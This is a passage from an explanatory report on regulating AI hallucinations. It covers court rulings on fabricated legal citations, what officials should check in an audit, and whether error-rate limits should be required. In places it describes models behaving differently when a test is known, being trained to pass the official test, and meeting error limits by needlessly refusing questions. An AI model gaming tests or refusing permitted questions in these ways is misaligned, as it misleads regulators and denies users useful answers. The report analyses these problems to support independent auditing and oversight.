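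Most rulings on invented legal citations concern the people who used the AI. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London heard two cases together. In one, a solicitor had relied on the client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in a brief were fabricated. It refused to award costs to the opposing lawyers, who hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

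In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a US federal appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with fabricated material and no longer accepted ignorance of AI's risks as an excuse. Published hallucination rates weaken that excuse further, because a professional who could have looked up a tool's error rate can hardly call its errors unforeseeable.

### What officials need from an audit

An audit good enough for choosing a product may not survive a legal challenge, where the other side will look for weaknesses.

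| Requirement | What an official should check |
|---|---|
| Independent auditor | Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could stop publication? |
| Sufficient access | Could the auditor see filter decisions, fallbacks and the full responses? |
| Named configuration | Is it the version that the affected customers used, on the relevant dates? |
| Defined metric | What counts as an error, and what is the total divided by? |
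| Stated uncertainty | Does the whole 95% range support the conclusion, after allowing for grader mistakes? |
| Private test items | Could the developer have trained on the questions or seen them in advance? |

Independence is the hardest to check from the audit report, since a biased auditor can follow every statistical rule and still choose easy questions. The best evidence on how to secure it comes from pollution auditing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.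 A regulator could arrange AI audits similarly, with developers paying into a fund and the regulator choosing the auditor.

The EU's code of practice offers some protection for outside evaluators who study systemic risks. Developers have to give them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Developers can't train on the evaluators' questions without permission or retaliate against them for publishing, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An auditor of an ordinary chatbot could ask for the same terms in a contract.

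A product's behavior may also differ when the developer knows about the test. OpenAI's higher cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. An official can reduce this risk by having the auditor run the test unannounced from an ordinary customer account.

In US federal courts, the auditor may also have to defend the method as an expert witness. Judges can consider whether others have tested the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether specialists generally accept it. An auditor who used a model grader should therefore bring the grader's measured error rates and the human labels used to calculate them.

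### Whether the law should require a minimum level of reliability

The AI Act lets each provider decide what level of accuracy is appropriate and defend the choice. A regulator could instead set a limit, for example that no more than 5% of a medical chatbot's answers may be wrong.

The case for fixed limits is strongest where customers can't judge quality themselves. A patient can't run 400 test questions before asking about a drug, and a small clinic may not have the staff to do it. A limit would also protect careful companies from rivals that undercut them by skipping testing, and give courts the standard that was missing in *Walters*.

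One objection is that no single error limit suits every use. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a tool that suggests search terms but unacceptable in one that calculates doses. Regulators could set separate limits for narrow uses, but they would need to agree on test items for each and update them as models improved.

A developer can train a model to pass the official test without making it more reliable. Keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly makes this harder, but companies would then have less chance to check whether a failing grade was correct.

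A bad system can pass even a sound test by luck. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers 6% of the time, and the rule allows at most 5 errors on 100 random questions. The chatbot has a 44% chance of passing. If the company can try three times with new questions and submit its best result, that chance rises above 80%. A fair rule would require the whole range of estimated error rates to fall within the limit, as the homework service's report does, and would count every attempt.

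The most serious objection to a limit on error rates is that a model can meet it by answering fewer questions. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong, which exceeds a 5% limit on wrong answers. Its developer then makes it refuse the 200 questions on which it is least confident, 45 of which it had answered wrongly. It now gives 35 wrong answers out of 800, or 4.4%, and passes. But patients have lost 155 correct answers, and some may turn to a less reliable source.

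Refusing more questions may be the right choice if wrong answers are dangerous enough, but a rule that counts only wrong answers gives the developer no reason to consider the useful answers lost. The regulator can reduce this problem by setting a minimum for coverage and a maximum for refusals of harmless requests alongside the error limit. Each limit has to apply separately to important subjects and languages, or a developer could meet the overall coverage minimum while refusing nearly every question in Welsh.

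On present evidence, fixed limits on error rates are easiest to justify for narrow uses, such as advising on drug doses, where errors do serious harm and experts agree on the right answers. For general chatbots, the standards for measuring confabulation and needless refusal are too immature to support a pass mark. Regulators could already require companies to publish both rates using common definitions, and penalise those whose figures fail an independent check.
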